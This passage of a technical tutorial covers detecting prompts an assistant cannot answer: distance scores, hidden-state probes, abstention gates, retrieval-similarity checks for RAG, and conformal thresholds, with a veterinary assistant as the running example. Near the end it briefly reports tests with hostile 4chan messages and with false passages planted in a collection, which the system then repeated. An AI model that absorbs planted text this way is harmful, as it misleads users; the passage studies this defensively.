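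The paper's score beat the strongest competing detector by 6.55%, but none of the eleven competitors was a one-class distance. The formula subtracts the distance to true answers from the distance to false ones, so a high value means that an answer resembles the true ones, although the accompanying text describes the reverse. False answers written on request may also differ from a model's spontaneous mistakes, in which case the score would detect deliberate falsehoods rather than those mistakes.

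Vazhentsev and colleagues instead use labels to train a linear regression on distance scores. They average the distances of reply tokens from known good answers at every layer, then reduce the layer averages to ten principal components. The regression predicts answer quality from these components. It usually equalled or beat the best distance score from a single layer, and it removes the need to choose a layer. On most datasets, 200 to 500 training examples did almost as well as several thousand.

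### Distances and probes on the same model

Vazhentsev and colleagues found that their regression on relative Mahalanobis distances beat a probe on the hidden states in 13 of 16 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B. When Stacey and colleagues tested the same methods on the same model, the probe performed much better than the regression. The table shows prediction-rejection ratios averaged over three short-answer datasets, CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA.

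| Method | Vazhentsev and colleagues | Stacey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer, no training | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Regression on Mahalanobis distances | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Regression on relative Mahalanobis distances | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Neural probe on middle-layer hidden states | 0.33 | 0.63 |

The first three rows nearly agree, so the two test setups must be similar. Only the probe's score changed much, nearly doubling. The groups probably trained the probe differently or read out different tokens. Stacey and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the reply's tokens, which worked best of the readouts they tried. A poorly trained probe can make distance features look better than they are, so a fair comparison requires equal effort on both.

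A well-trained probe has an advantage over a distance score because it can use the direction in which a hidden state departs from the mean. Reducing a hidden state of 4,096 entries to one distance per layer discards that direction, and no later regression on the distances can recover it.

Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, compared two sets of features using the same sparse linear regression. The first set was the hidden states. For the second, they fitted two models of how each coordinate changes from one layer to the next, one on questions the language model had answered correctly and one on questions it had got wrong, and used the ratio of the two likelihoods as a feature. This ratio is similar to the difference between two distances, but more elaborate.

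Raw hidden states and the ratios gave nearly the same AUROC when used to predict whether four models had answered multiple-choice questions correctly. With Llama 3.1 8B, raw hidden states reached 0.811 and the ratios 0.812, and the gaps were even smaller for the other three models. Features modelled only on correct answers were at most 0.02 worse than raw hidden states. In every case, the regression that used these features was trained on labels for both classes, which again suggests that most of the performance comes from the labels.

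Saghir's results on hateful tweets and Anthropic's on harmful requests also favor training a classifier on labelled examples over using a score that needs no labels when the type of failure is known, though neither experiment used unanswerable questions.

### From one kind of unanswerable question to another

A probe may fail on unanswerable questions unlike those in its training data. Kamiński and colleagues tested this by training a probe on one dataset and applying it unchanged to another. They used six models of 8 to 31 billion parameters from four families. The datasets were SUM and UMWP for math, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue for questions about passages, and SelfAware and KUQ for questions that no one can answer.

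| Training and test data | AUROC across the six models |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average of four datasets) | 0.94–0.98 |
| One math set to the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage set to the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between the math sets and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on four datasets | 0.66–0.94 |
| Between the math sets and SQuAD 2.0, layer chosen on six datasets | 0.38–0.94 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

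Probes transfer fairly well between datasets whose prompts are unanswerable for the same reason. Transfer between math problems and questions about passages depends heavily on the model and layer. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ to the datasets used to select the layer changed the chosen layer in three of the six models, and this alone lowered the worst result from 0.66 to 0.38.

A probe trained on SelfAware works almost perfectly on SelfAware itself but fails to detect the incomplete math problems in SUM. One explanation is that models represent questions no one can answer separately from questions with missing information. Another is that the probe learned SelfAware's style, since word counts alone nearly separate the dataset's two classes. Subtracting the influence of word frequencies raised transfer from SelfAware to SUM to between 0.53 and 0.80, so style explains at least part of the failure.

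They also compared the directions that separate the classes in each dataset. In the original coordinates, the direction for questions that no one can answer was distinct from the other two in all six models. After whitening, as in LDA, it was no longer reliably distinct in any of them. Angles between directions depend on the coordinate system, so they can't show whether the representations are separate, and the researchers leave that question open.

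*Detecting (Un)answerability* reports better transfer the other way. Directions from passage datasets reached F1 scores of 71% to 79% on SelfAware with a recalibrated threshold, compared with 46% to 57% without one. On CREPE, a set of forum questions with false premises, the recalibrated scores were only 59% to 62%. A veterinary practice that trains a probe on questions that omit an animal's weight can't count on it to catch questions about invented drugs.

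### Conversations and gates

Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task piece by piece, and labelled each turn by whether the model had enough information yet. In such a conversation, a user might write that her dog needs prednisone, give the dose per kilogram in a second message and add the dog's weight in a third. The assistant should wait for the weight before it gives the total dose.

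Probes trained on single questions failed at this. In three of the four models tested, their AUROC at middle and late layers was between 0.20 and 0.55, so they often ranked the turns in the wrong order. In 74% to 98% of the conversations, the probes classified the information as sufficient too early, usually by one or two turns.

Probes trained on the conversations scored 0.93, but so did a rule that used only the turn's position in the conversation. Among turns at the same position, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.86, and a word-count classifier on the user's messages scored 0.79. The hidden states clearly contain the information, but a probe that reads them may work no better than a classifier that reads the text.

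The researchers then used probes to decide when a model should abstain. For single questions, they trained each probe on datasets that covered other reasons for unanswerability, converted its score to a probability, and replaced the model's reply with a fixed refusal when that probability exceeded 0.5. The table shows the share of cases in which the system refused an unanswerable question or correctly answered an answerable one.

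| System | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Probe gate | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.515 |
| One-line instruction to abstain when unsure | 0.636 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.582 |

The gate clearly beat the unmodified model but trailed a one-line instruction by 0.05 to 0.09, mainly because of its threshold. On Qwen and Granite, the models the researchers checked for this, the gate refused 94% to 99% of math problems and none of the SQuAD questions. Within each dataset, the probe still usually ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones. A builder with labelled examples of the right kind could set a better threshold, so the test is stricter than many real applications.

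Slobodkin and colleagues had already found that a simple instruction that the question might be unanswerable raised one model's F1 for recognizing unanswerable SQuAD questions from 37% to 92%. However, the instruction also made answers to answerable questions worse, by about 8 points on average across models and datasets. A probe gate has to do better than this instruction to justify the extra work.

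In conversations, Kamiński and colleagues used the probe as a gate to decide when the model should ask a clarifying question, which a simulated user then answered. Between 74% and 88% of the gate's questions came at turns where information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% of randomly timed questions. But the gate improved the final answers in only two of the four models and made them worse in one. Restating the user's messages before the final answer worked about as well as the gate or better.

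Better detection would have helped little, since a gate with access to the true labels raised the share of correct final answers by at most 0.08 over the probe gate. Models often recovered from a premature answer once the missing information arrived, and they didn't always make good use of the clarifications they received. The researchers therefore advise against using their gates as a safeguard.

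### When the data shift

A probe can also fail because the subject, task or format changes, even if the type of failure it detects stays the same. Stacey and colleagues measured this with progressively less familiar training data. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios for Llama 3.1 8B on datasets with short answers.

| Training data | Neural probe | Answer probability | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
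| The test dataset's own training part | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| A mix of datasets without the test dataset | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The probe beat the model's own answer probability only on familiar data. On datasets with long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.03 and 0.12. In plots of the hidden states, correct and incorrect answers were still separable within each dataset, but the direction separating them differed between datasets. Retraining on the new data could therefore restore the probe's performance.

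The hybrid in the last column uses a distance score to decide how far to trust the probe. It ranks a query's Mahalanobis distance among those of the N training examples and divides the rank by N + 1 to get R. The final score is

(0.5 − R) × probe score + (0.5 + R) × answer-probability score, if R ≤ 0.5

When R is above 0.5, the hybrid uses only the answer probability. For the three least familiar kinds of training data, the hybrid performs exactly as well as the answer probability alone, which suggests that nearly every query exceeded that limit. Here the distance score only had to detect that queries were outside the probe's training data, not that answers were wrong.

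However, the hybrid needs a reliable fallback. On long answers, the fallback, answer probability, was no better than chance, and the hybrid's score dropped to 0.20 on familiar data, below the probe's 0.32. As when setting a threshold, a builder should also rank distances against examples left out of the fit.

### Choosing by the labels available

A probe detects the kind of failure in its training examples and may miss others. A distance score needs no examples of failure and can react to kinds that nobody anticipated, but a large value doesn't show why the prompt is unusual. The prompt may, for example, be in Swahili, off topic or very long, and each calls for a different response. A positive result from a probe for missing information at least suggests asking for that information.

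A linear probe can also give confident predictions for prompts far from anything in its training data. In the two-dimensional example, the query (20, −1) has a difference of 20 − 8 − 16 = −4, which puts the odds that it is answerable at about 7 to 1. Yet it lies more than nine standard deviations from the answerable mean. The distance to the nearer class shows that the query is unfamiliar, so the two scores are useful together.

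The numbers in the following table are rules of thumb based on the calculations and experiments above.

| Labels available | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Familiar prompts only | A distance score for off-topic prompts; an instruction to abstain for unanswerable ones |
| 10 to 100 unanswerable prompts for one reason, plus answerable ones | Difference-in-means, or LDA with strong shrinkage and a covariance matrix that also uses the familiar prompts |
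| A few hundred per class for one reason | A regularized logistic probe, compared with difference-in-means |
| A few hundred per class for each of several reasons | One probe per reason, each with its own threshold |
| Replies graded as correct or incorrect | A probe on the reply's averaged hidden states, compared with the answer probability; it predicts errors, not answerability |
| Labelled conversations | A probe trained on conversation turns, compared with word counts and turn position |

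For the veterinary assistant, the work could proceed as follows:

1. Add an instruction to ask for missing information and measure how often the assistant still names a dose without a weight. If this rarely happens, a probe may not be worth building.
2. Write minimal pairs for the failures that remain, following the earlier test protocol and starting with a few hundred about missing weights.
3. Train difference-in-means and a logistic probe on a middle layer. Compare both with the distance score and a word-count classifier on the same test prompts.
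4. Leave out one group of pairs at a time, such as all questions about cats or all questions about insulin, and test on that group. If the AUROC drops sharply, add more varied examples.
5. Test the probe on other reasons for unanswerability and in conversations before relying on it there. Collect new labels wherever it fails.
6. Fit a distance score to the probe's training prompts, with a separate mean for each class. When a new prompt is far from both means, ignore the probe's result and use the fallback for unfamiliar prompts.

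## Measuring distance from a query to a document collection

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers from documents it fetches from a fixed collection, so a builder can also measure how far a query lies from that collection. Suppose the veterinary practice gives its assistant medicine leaflets and advice sheets. The assistant should decline a question it can't answer from these documents, even if owners have often asked similar questions.

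### Scores the retriever already computes

A typical RAG system splits its documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector with an embedding model. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too, computes its cosine similarity to the passages, and puts the closest few into the chat model's prompt. Their similarities, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_k, are therefore available before the chat model reads anything. A builder can use them in several ways:

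- The top score s₁ is one minus the cosine distance to the closest passage.
- The k-th score s_k gives a nearest-neighbor distance, 1 − s_k.
- The average of the k scores depends less on any single passage.
- The gap s₁ − s_k measures how far the best passage stands out from the rest.

Invented scores for three queries to the veterinary collection show how these signals can disagree.

| Query | Five highest similarities | Top | Average | Gap |
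|---|---|---|---|---|
| What if I miss one of my dog's thyroid tablets? (One passage answers this.) | 0.81, 0.62, 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| How long does a dose of prednisone act in dogs? (Many passages on prednisone, none with the answer.) | 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77, 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 0.21, 0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

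The top score and the average both flag the question about Australia but not the one about prednisone, which the average ranks as the best supported of the three. The gap flags both questions that lack an answer, but it would also flag an answerable question if five leaflets all answered it.

The embedding model is usually separate from the chat model and much smaller. Its vectors differ from the chat model's hidden states, so a mean, covariance matrix or threshold fitted to one set doesn't apply to the other.

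### Comparing with questions or with passages

A question may be ten words long and a passage two hundred, and the question asks for facts that the passage states. Embedding models for search learn to place a question near the passages that answer it, but some systematic difference between question and passage embeddings can remain. A Mahalanobis distance fitted to the passages might therefore be high for every question. The threshold for a query-to-passage score also has to be set using questions, because similarities between passages may be much higher than those between questions and passages.

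The alternative is to compare the query with earlier questions that the collection could answer. This removes the difference in form, but the score then doesn't depend on the collection. If the practice deleted its insulin leaflets, new insulin questions would still be close to the old ones, while their similarity to the closest passage would probably drop. Questions about newly added leaflets would look unfamiliar until someone added example questions.

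Question-to-question distance also has trouble with neighboring subjects. In *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025) generated reference questions from women's health guidelines. A score based on the five nearest questions separated them from general and other medical questions with an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC fell to 0.855 on harder cases, which the researchers made by replacing terms in the reference questions with counterparts from other specialties, such as "uterus" with "prostate". A small network trained on both easy and hard off-topic examples reached 0.961 on the hard ones. A trained score fell below 0.60 when the training data had no hard examples, so a builder who can't supply them may do better with the neighbor distance.

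### Sixteen collections

*Knowing When Not to Answer: Lightweight KB-Aligned OOD Detection for Safe RAG* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering 16 domains, including COVID-19 vaccines, substance use, chess, law and cooking. It is unrelated to the paper by Kamiński and colleagues with the same main title. For each domain, the off-topic queries came from the other domains and matched the in-scope queries in number, so guessing would be right half the time.

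Their method uses the collection to choose coordinates:

1. Embed the documents and find the 200 principal components with the most variance.
2. Keep a few of them. One version keeps those with the most variance. The other uses a t-test to find those in which in-scope and off-topic training queries differ most clearly.
3. Project the training queries and the new query onto these components.
4. Find the training queries within a fixed radius of the new one and adopt the majority label. If there are none, treat the query as off-topic.

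The last step compares queries with other queries and needs both in-scope and off-topic examples. The researchers also tried box-shaped neighborhoods and classifiers trained on the same coordinates. Their Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor baselines use all 768 dimensions and measure distance to in-scope queries, not documents. The table gives accuracies.

| Detector | Average dimensions | COVID-19 | Substance use | Average of 16 domains | Real hostile queries |
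|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 768 | 0.990 | 0.800 | 0.930 | 0.761 |
| Nearest neighbors, k = 3 | 768 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.706 |
| Radius rule, most variance | 7 | 0.942 | 0.940 | 0.909 | 0.682 |
| Radius rule, clearest difference | 13 | 0.985 | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.761 |
| Support vector machine (a trained classifier), clearest difference | 136 | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.954 | 0.607 |

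Mahalanobis distance was the best detector on COVID-19 and one of the worst on substance use. Both domains had fewer queries (515 and 629) than each vector had entries (768), so a shortage of data alone doesn't explain the difference. The substance-use collection covers drugs, mental health, treatment and recovery, and a single mean may describe such a mixture badly. Nearest-neighbor detectors don't use a single center, which may be why they did equally well on both domains. The reported accuracies fit a test set of 206 queries, in which case the lead of Mahalanobis distance on COVID-19 (0.990 against 0.976) is only three queries.

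The COVID-19 results may also partly reflect repeated questions. When the off-topic examples were machine-written attacks, some rules worked best with a radius of 0.01, which accepts a query only if a training query is extremely close to it. About 44% of the test queries still had such a neighbor, and only half of the test set was in scope. This suggests that most in-scope test questions had near-copies in the training data.

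### Hostile queries and rewritten questions

The last column of the table uses messages that malicious users, organized on the forum 4chan, sent to a real vaccine chatbot. The researchers labelled 201 of them by whether the collection could answer them. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.761, but rejecting every message would probably have scored about the same. A box rule that flagged over 99% of the hostile messages in a related test scored 0.766 here, so about three quarters of this sample was probably off-topic.

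A separate test compared the detectors with GPT-4o on 300 queries. Half were COVID-19 questions that GPT-4o had rewritten to share as few words as possible with the originals, and half were 4chan messages. GPT-4o received lists of in-scope and attack queries in its prompt. The best local detector was a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each class with several Gaussians.

| Detector | In-scope queries accepted, of 150 | Off-topic queries caught, of 150 | Correct, of 300 |
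|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 134 | 48 | 182 |
| GPT-4o | 126 | 89 | 215 |
| Radius rule | 73 | 98 | 171 |

The Gaussian mixture let through two thirds of the off-topic messages. The radius rule caught more of them but rejected over half of the legitimate questions, which fits the suspicion that it had relied on near-copies. GPT-4o did better overall but missed 61 messages. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a current one would probably do better.

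Some of the misses may be labeling errors. The researchers had found that the collection could answer some 4chan messages, but they don't report checking each of the 150 in this test. An automated judge rated the relevance of replies at 4.41 out of 5 for messages the Gaussian mixture had accepted and 3.54 for those it had rejected. That would make sense if some accepted messages were ordinary vaccine questions.

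The local detectors are much faster than a call to GPT-4o, which took 3.2 seconds. Once the query has a vector, the radius rules take about 18 microseconds, the trained classifiers 26, nearest neighbors 27 and Mahalanobis distance 684. All take less than a millisecond, so the differences between them hardly matter next to the time a chat model needs to reply.

### Testing a query against synthetic questions

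A new system may have no log of answerable questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Know What You Are Talking About?*, generate them from the collection and then use a goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a new value is plausible under a known distribution:

1. Give a language model one passage at a time and have it write a question with its answer. Requiring the answer helps to ensure that the passage contains it.
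2. For each of the N synthetic questions, compute a distance to the collection, such as the negative of the top similarity.
3. Compute the same distance for the new query.
4. Count the synthetic questions that lie farther from the collection than the query does, and divide by N + 1. The result is the p-value.
5. Reject the query if the p-value is at most a chosen level, such as 0.05.

If 9 of 300 synthetic questions are farther from the document collection than the query is, the p-value is 9/301, or about 0.03, and the system rejects the query. The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It controls the share of answerable queries that are rejected, but only to the extent that real questions resemble the synthetic ones.

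Li and colleagues tried this on two medical collections, one of 18 textbooks and one of the abstracts in PubMed. For each collection, they used one question dataset derived from it as the answerable queries and other datasets as the unanswerable ones. The table gives AUROCs for the top similarity.

| Source of the unanswerable questions | Textbooks | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (three datasets) | 0.998–1.000 | 0.994–0.999 |
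| Indian medical entrance exams | 0.946 | 0.829 |
| Medical questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.854 | 0.744 |
| Biomedical research questions (BioASQ) | 0.968 | 0.657 |

General questions were easy to detect, like other far-OOD prompts. The low values for medical questions are harder to interpret because the labels depend on which dataset a question came from. PubMed abstracts may well answer many of the BioASQ questions. If so, high similarity is correct for those questions, and the value of 0.657 isn't a failure.

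Averaging over the 32 closest passages helped slightly on the textbooks but lowered the BioASQ result on PubMed to 0.581. One abstract can be enough to answer a question, and the average dilutes its score with 31 others. MedCPT, an embedding model specialized for medical search, led to the most accurate answers on the textbook questions but was the worst of six retrievers at detecting questions outside the collection. A builder should therefore test retrieval and abstention separately.

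Li and colleagues also fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the vectors of 300 synthetic questions, so this score compares questions with other questions. On everyday common-sense questions it reached an AUROC of only 0.718, compared with almost 1 for similarity to the textbooks. Three hundred vectors are too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions. The synthetic questions also differed from the real exam questions, so the distance may have flagged the real ones as unusual. For similarity to passages, 100 answerable questions were enough to estimate the distribution of scores.

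The mismatch between synthetic and real questions also affected the threshold. On the textbooks, at the 5% level, a threshold based on real exam questions caught 76% of questions from a research dataset, while one based on synthetic questions caught 53%. On PubMed, where synthetic and real questions had similar scores, the two thresholds performed almost equally well.

Rejecting off-topic queries before retrieval can prevent errors that retrieved passages would introduce. GPT-3.5 answered 59.3% of the common-sense questions correctly without documents but only 29.0% with passages from the medical textbooks. If its scope allows, a system can answer such questions without retrieval instead of declining them.

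### Three reasons the collection doesn't help

The tests above mostly concern subjects that the collection doesn't cover, but a RAG system can also lack an answer for other reasons.

| Failure | Veterinary example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The topic is absent from the collection | A question about a rabbit's claws, when all documents concern dogs and cats | Low similarity to every passage |
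| The topic is present but the answer is absent | A question about how long a drug acts, when its leaflet gives only the dose and storage time | A check that reads the passages |
| The answer is present but the system doesn't retrieve it | The answer is in the tenth-closest passage, and the system fetches three | Partly the pattern of scores; otherwise a check that reads the passages, followed by another search |

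The prednisone question without the dog's weight doesn't fit any of these rows. The system can retrieve the correct dosing rule from the collection, but no document will state this dog's weight. Similarity would be high, and only a check that compares the question with the rule can detect that the weight is missing.

### When the topic is present but the answer isn't

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran a RAG system on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, with 950 passages and 300 questions from SQuAD 2.0. The highest similarity between a question and any passage separated answerable questions from those on topics outside the collection with an AUROC of 0.97. It separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones on topics within the collection less well, with an AUROC of 0.68.

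We can convert these AUROCs to error rates if we assume that both groups' scores follow normal distributions with equal spread. If the threshold accepts 95% of answerable questions, an AUROC of 0.97 means the system also accepts about 16% of the questions on absent topics. With an AUROC of 0.68, it accepts about 84% of the questions with absent answers.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, later compared this similarity with two scores from models that read the question and the passage together. The first is a cross-encoder's relevance score for the pair. The second is the no-answer margin from an extractive question-answering model, which is the difference between the model's score for the answer it selects from the passage and its score for the passage containing no answer. The table shows AUROCs for detecting unanswerable questions.

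| Score | SQuAD 2.0 | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity from the embedding model | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Cross-encoder relevance, trained on MS MARCO | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| No-answer margin, trained on SQuAD | 0.86 | 0.70 |

Each model that reads the passage did best on the data it had been trained on and worse than plain similarity on the other dataset. Reading the passage therefore doesn't guarantee a better score, and a builder who tests on only one public dataset could pick the wrong scorer. The relevance score probably did poorly on SQuAD because a passage can be highly relevant to a question without answering it.

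Artificial test cases can hide this weakness. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests searches for the files a programmer would need to resolve a reported issue. When the test included artificial no-answer cases, abstaining on low top scores raised a keyword method's success rate from 0.461 to 0.496. When the test included only natural issues for which the code contained no useful file, abstaining improved none of the three search methods. The thresholds came from other code repositories, so the result applies to thresholds carried over to a new collection, not to thresholds tuned on it.

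### When retrieval misses the answer

*The Magnitude Mirage* (Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) tested whether similarity scores can predict that a search has missed every relevant document. It used 11 retrievers and 28 datasets, some of which require logical reasoning or attention to dates. For example, a document about the right drug but the wrong year can be very similar to a question but useless for answering it.

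On the logical datasets, the top score performed close to chance for every retriever, with AUROCs of 0.52 to 0.61. The gap between the highest and the k-th score did better. With k = 25, it raised the AUROC of the retriever Instructor-Large from 0.583 to 0.724 on ordinary searches. It also raised the AUROC of another retriever, Qwen, from 0.536 to 0.661 on searches that involve dates. Several other measures of spread worked about as well, giving embedding-based retrievers AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.65 on the logical datasets.

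These gains had a moderate effect on the final answers. The system got 63.5% right when it answered all of the logical questions, and 65.6% when it answered only the quarter with the highest top scores. When it chose the quarter by the gap instead, it got 71.0% right.

A builder with labelled searches can combine the scores instead of choosing one. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Faysse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Trustworthy Reranking*, sort the scores of ten candidate documents and fit a linear regression that predicts how good the ranking is:

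u = β₀ + β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + … + β₁₀s₁₀

The top score, the average and the gap are all special cases of the regression. The gap, for example, has β₁ = 1, β₁₀ = −1 and every other coefficient equal to zero. The regression did better than these fixed rules in tests on 22 models and six datasets. It is trained on whether the right documents ranked highly, so it doesn't learn to recognize questions that no document answers unless the builder adds such questions to the training data.

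Retrieving more text after a suspected miss can reduce both correct answers and correct abstentions. On the Raspberry Pi, giving the model five passages instead of three reduced correct answers from 75% to 52%. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for abstention in RAG, compared 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. With a single search, they correctly abstained on an average of 56.4% of unanswerable questions, up from 17.1% without retrieval. With repeated searches, that average fell to 46.4%, while the share of answerable questions they attempted rose only from 97.3% to 97.9%.

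### Checks that read the passage

*Sufficient Context* (2024) describes a more direct check, in which a language model judges whether the retrieved text contains enough information to answer the question. This judgment was correct 93% of the time. Because the model receives only the retrieved passages, the check can't tell whether a missing answer is absent from the collection or the search failed to find it. The paper also combines the judgment with the answering model's confidence, since that model may answer correctly even when the text is insufficient.

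The instruction has to ask whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the query. Li and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the query's relevance to the retrieved text from 0 to 1, and on common-sense questions the ratings separated answerable from unanswerable queries no better than guessing. GPT-3.5 gave the highest rating to a question about playing games with children, although the retrieved passages were about family violence. Both models are old, but even a perfect relevance rating would not show whether a passage contains the answer.

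Checking whether the reply's words appear in the passage is not enough either. In the Raspberry Pi test, 96% of the 7-billion-parameter model's substantive answers to questions labelled unanswerable matched words in the retrieved text. The veterinary assistant's reply would pass this check even if it gave a leaflet's storage time as the duration of the drug's effect.

A reading check also can't detect false text. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaces the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and mixes the passage with four that contain no answer. In these tests, asking small models to abstain didn't work reliably. A similarity score would hardly change, because the altered passage is still about the same subject. When Feretzakis and Papaspyridis planted false passages for 30 questions that the system had answered correctly, it got none of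 them right. It gave the planted answer to 14, and 13 of these passed the similarity threshold and both checks on the reply. Protecting the collection from errors and tampering is therefore a separate task.

A probe on the chat model's hidden states can also serve as a reader once the passages are in the prompt, but its threshold may need adjusting for a new collection.

### A two-stage procedure

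Similarity is cheap and works well for absent topics, while a reading check is slower and can find absent answers. The veterinary practice could combine them as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred real questions that the documents answer, with a staff member confirming each one. Use synthetic questions until enough real ones are available.
2. Compute the top score, the average and the gap for these questions and for some near-topic questions that the collection can't answer. Keep the signal that separates them best.
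3. Set a lenient threshold that accepts nearly all answerable questions. Decline queries below it or send them to a person, without calling the chat model.
4. For the remaining queries, have a language model read the question and the passages. It should choose between "sufficient", "missing from the passages" and "missing from the question".
5. If the passages lack the answer, search once more with different wording and repeat the check. If they still lack it, the assistant tells the owner that the documents don't cover this point.
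6. If the question lacks something, such as the dog's weight, the assistant asks for it.

A rough calculation shows why the first threshold should be lenient. Suppose that of 1,000 queries, 800 are answerable, 100 concern absent topics and 100 have absent answers. The calculation uses the AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.68 with the same normal approximation, assumes a reading check that is right for 93% of both answerable and unanswerable questions, and omits a second search.

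| Answerable queries accepted by the first stage | Queries that the second stage must read | Unanswerable queries that get an answer | Answerable queries rejected by either stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 860 | 7 | 93 |
| 99% | 924 | 9 | 63 |

Without the reading check, 100 unanswerable queries would get an answer at the 95% threshold. With it, raising the first stage's acceptance rate to 99% keeps 30 more answerable queries and lets through only two more unanswerable ones, but requires 64 more calls to the reading model. A stricter first threshold makes sense mainly if off-topic queries are common or those calls are expensive.

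The practice can test all three failures with the same questions. For example, with a question about insulin that the leaflets answer, it first removes every document on insulin. It then restores the documents without the sentences that contain the answer. Finally, it restores everything but withholds the right passage from the search results. Similarity should drop clearly in the first condition and may barely change in the second. In the third, the reading check should show that the answer is missing, and the second search should find it.

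## Setting the threshold and checking the detector in use

A builder can set the threshold using only familiar prompts, but these must be left out of the fit because distances are larger on fresh data.

### A threshold from ranks

The standard method is conformal calibration, which Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply to outlier detection. For n calibration prompts and a target false-flag rate α, it works as follows:

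1. Score the n familiar prompts with the finished detector and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
2. Compute k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
3. Flag a new prompt if its score is above the k-th smallest.

With 499 calibration scores and a 5% target, k is 0.95 × 500 = 475, so the threshold is the 475th smallest score and 24 scores lie above it. A new familiar prompt is equally likely to take any of the 500 ranks among itself and the calibration prompts. The system flags it only if it ranks in the top 25, so the probability of a flag is 25/500, or 5%. This holds for any score and any distribution. A 5% target needs at least 19 calibration prompts and a 1% target at least 99, because with fewer, k is larger than the number of calibration prompts.

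The rule is the p-value test described earlier for synthetic questions, with one added to the count before dividing by n + 1. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of familiar prompts score at least this high, not that the prompt has a 1% chance of being familiar.

The 5% rate is an average over all the calibration sets a builder might have drawn. With 499 prompts, the rate for any one set has a 90% chance of being between about 3.5% and 6.7%. Using the 481st smallest score as the threshold instead of the 475th keeps the rate at or below 5% with a probability of about 90%. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) shows how to find such a rank from the beta distribution. Using more calibration prompts also makes the rate vary less between sets. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) applied the conformal rule to phishing email classifiers in *ConformalGuard* and recommend at least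 1,000 calibration examples for a 1% target.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The argument about ranks assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration prompts and the new familiar prompt is equally likely. This assumption fails if staff wrote the calibration questions before launch and owners write differently, or if the questions were collected in winter and the detector is used in tick season. When Bista and colleagues calibrated a classifier on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on legitimate emails from another, it flagged 2.1% of them instead of the intended 1%.

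Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the false-alarm rate averaged over all familiar prompts. If 5% of the veterinary practice's questions are long discharge letters, a detector that flags all of them and nothing else meets a 5% target exactly.

The rule also guarantees nothing about the share of unfamiliar prompts caught. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets conformal thresholds for scores on the hidden states of frozen language models. In one test, newsgroup posts were familiar and sentence pairs for logical inference were unfamiliar. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.84 but caught none of the sentence pairs. This can happen when unfamiliar prompts score above most familiar ones but below the highest few percent. A detector with an AUROC as high as 0.95 can catch nothing at a 5% false-flag rate.

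### How many flags are right

Suppose the veterinary assistant receives 10,000 prompts, of which 200 are unfamiliar, and the threshold accepts 95% of familiar prompts. Suppose also that the detector's FAR@95 is 0.255, the value Liu and colleagues measured for Mahalanobis distance on banking requests with the 65B LLaMA model. The detector then wrongly flags 490 of the 9,800 familiar prompts. It catches 149 of the 200 unfamiliar prompts and misses 51, so only 23% of its 639 flags are correct.

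This share depends heavily on how common unfamiliar prompts are:

| Unfamiliar prompts per 10,000 | Caught | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 499 | 3% |
| 200 | 149 | 490 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 745 | 450 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 3,725 | 250 | 94% |

The AUROC is 0.951 in every row. It is calculated from pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar prompt, so it does not depend on how often each kind arrives. A test set that is half unfamiliar corresponds to the last row, while live traffic may be closer to the first two.

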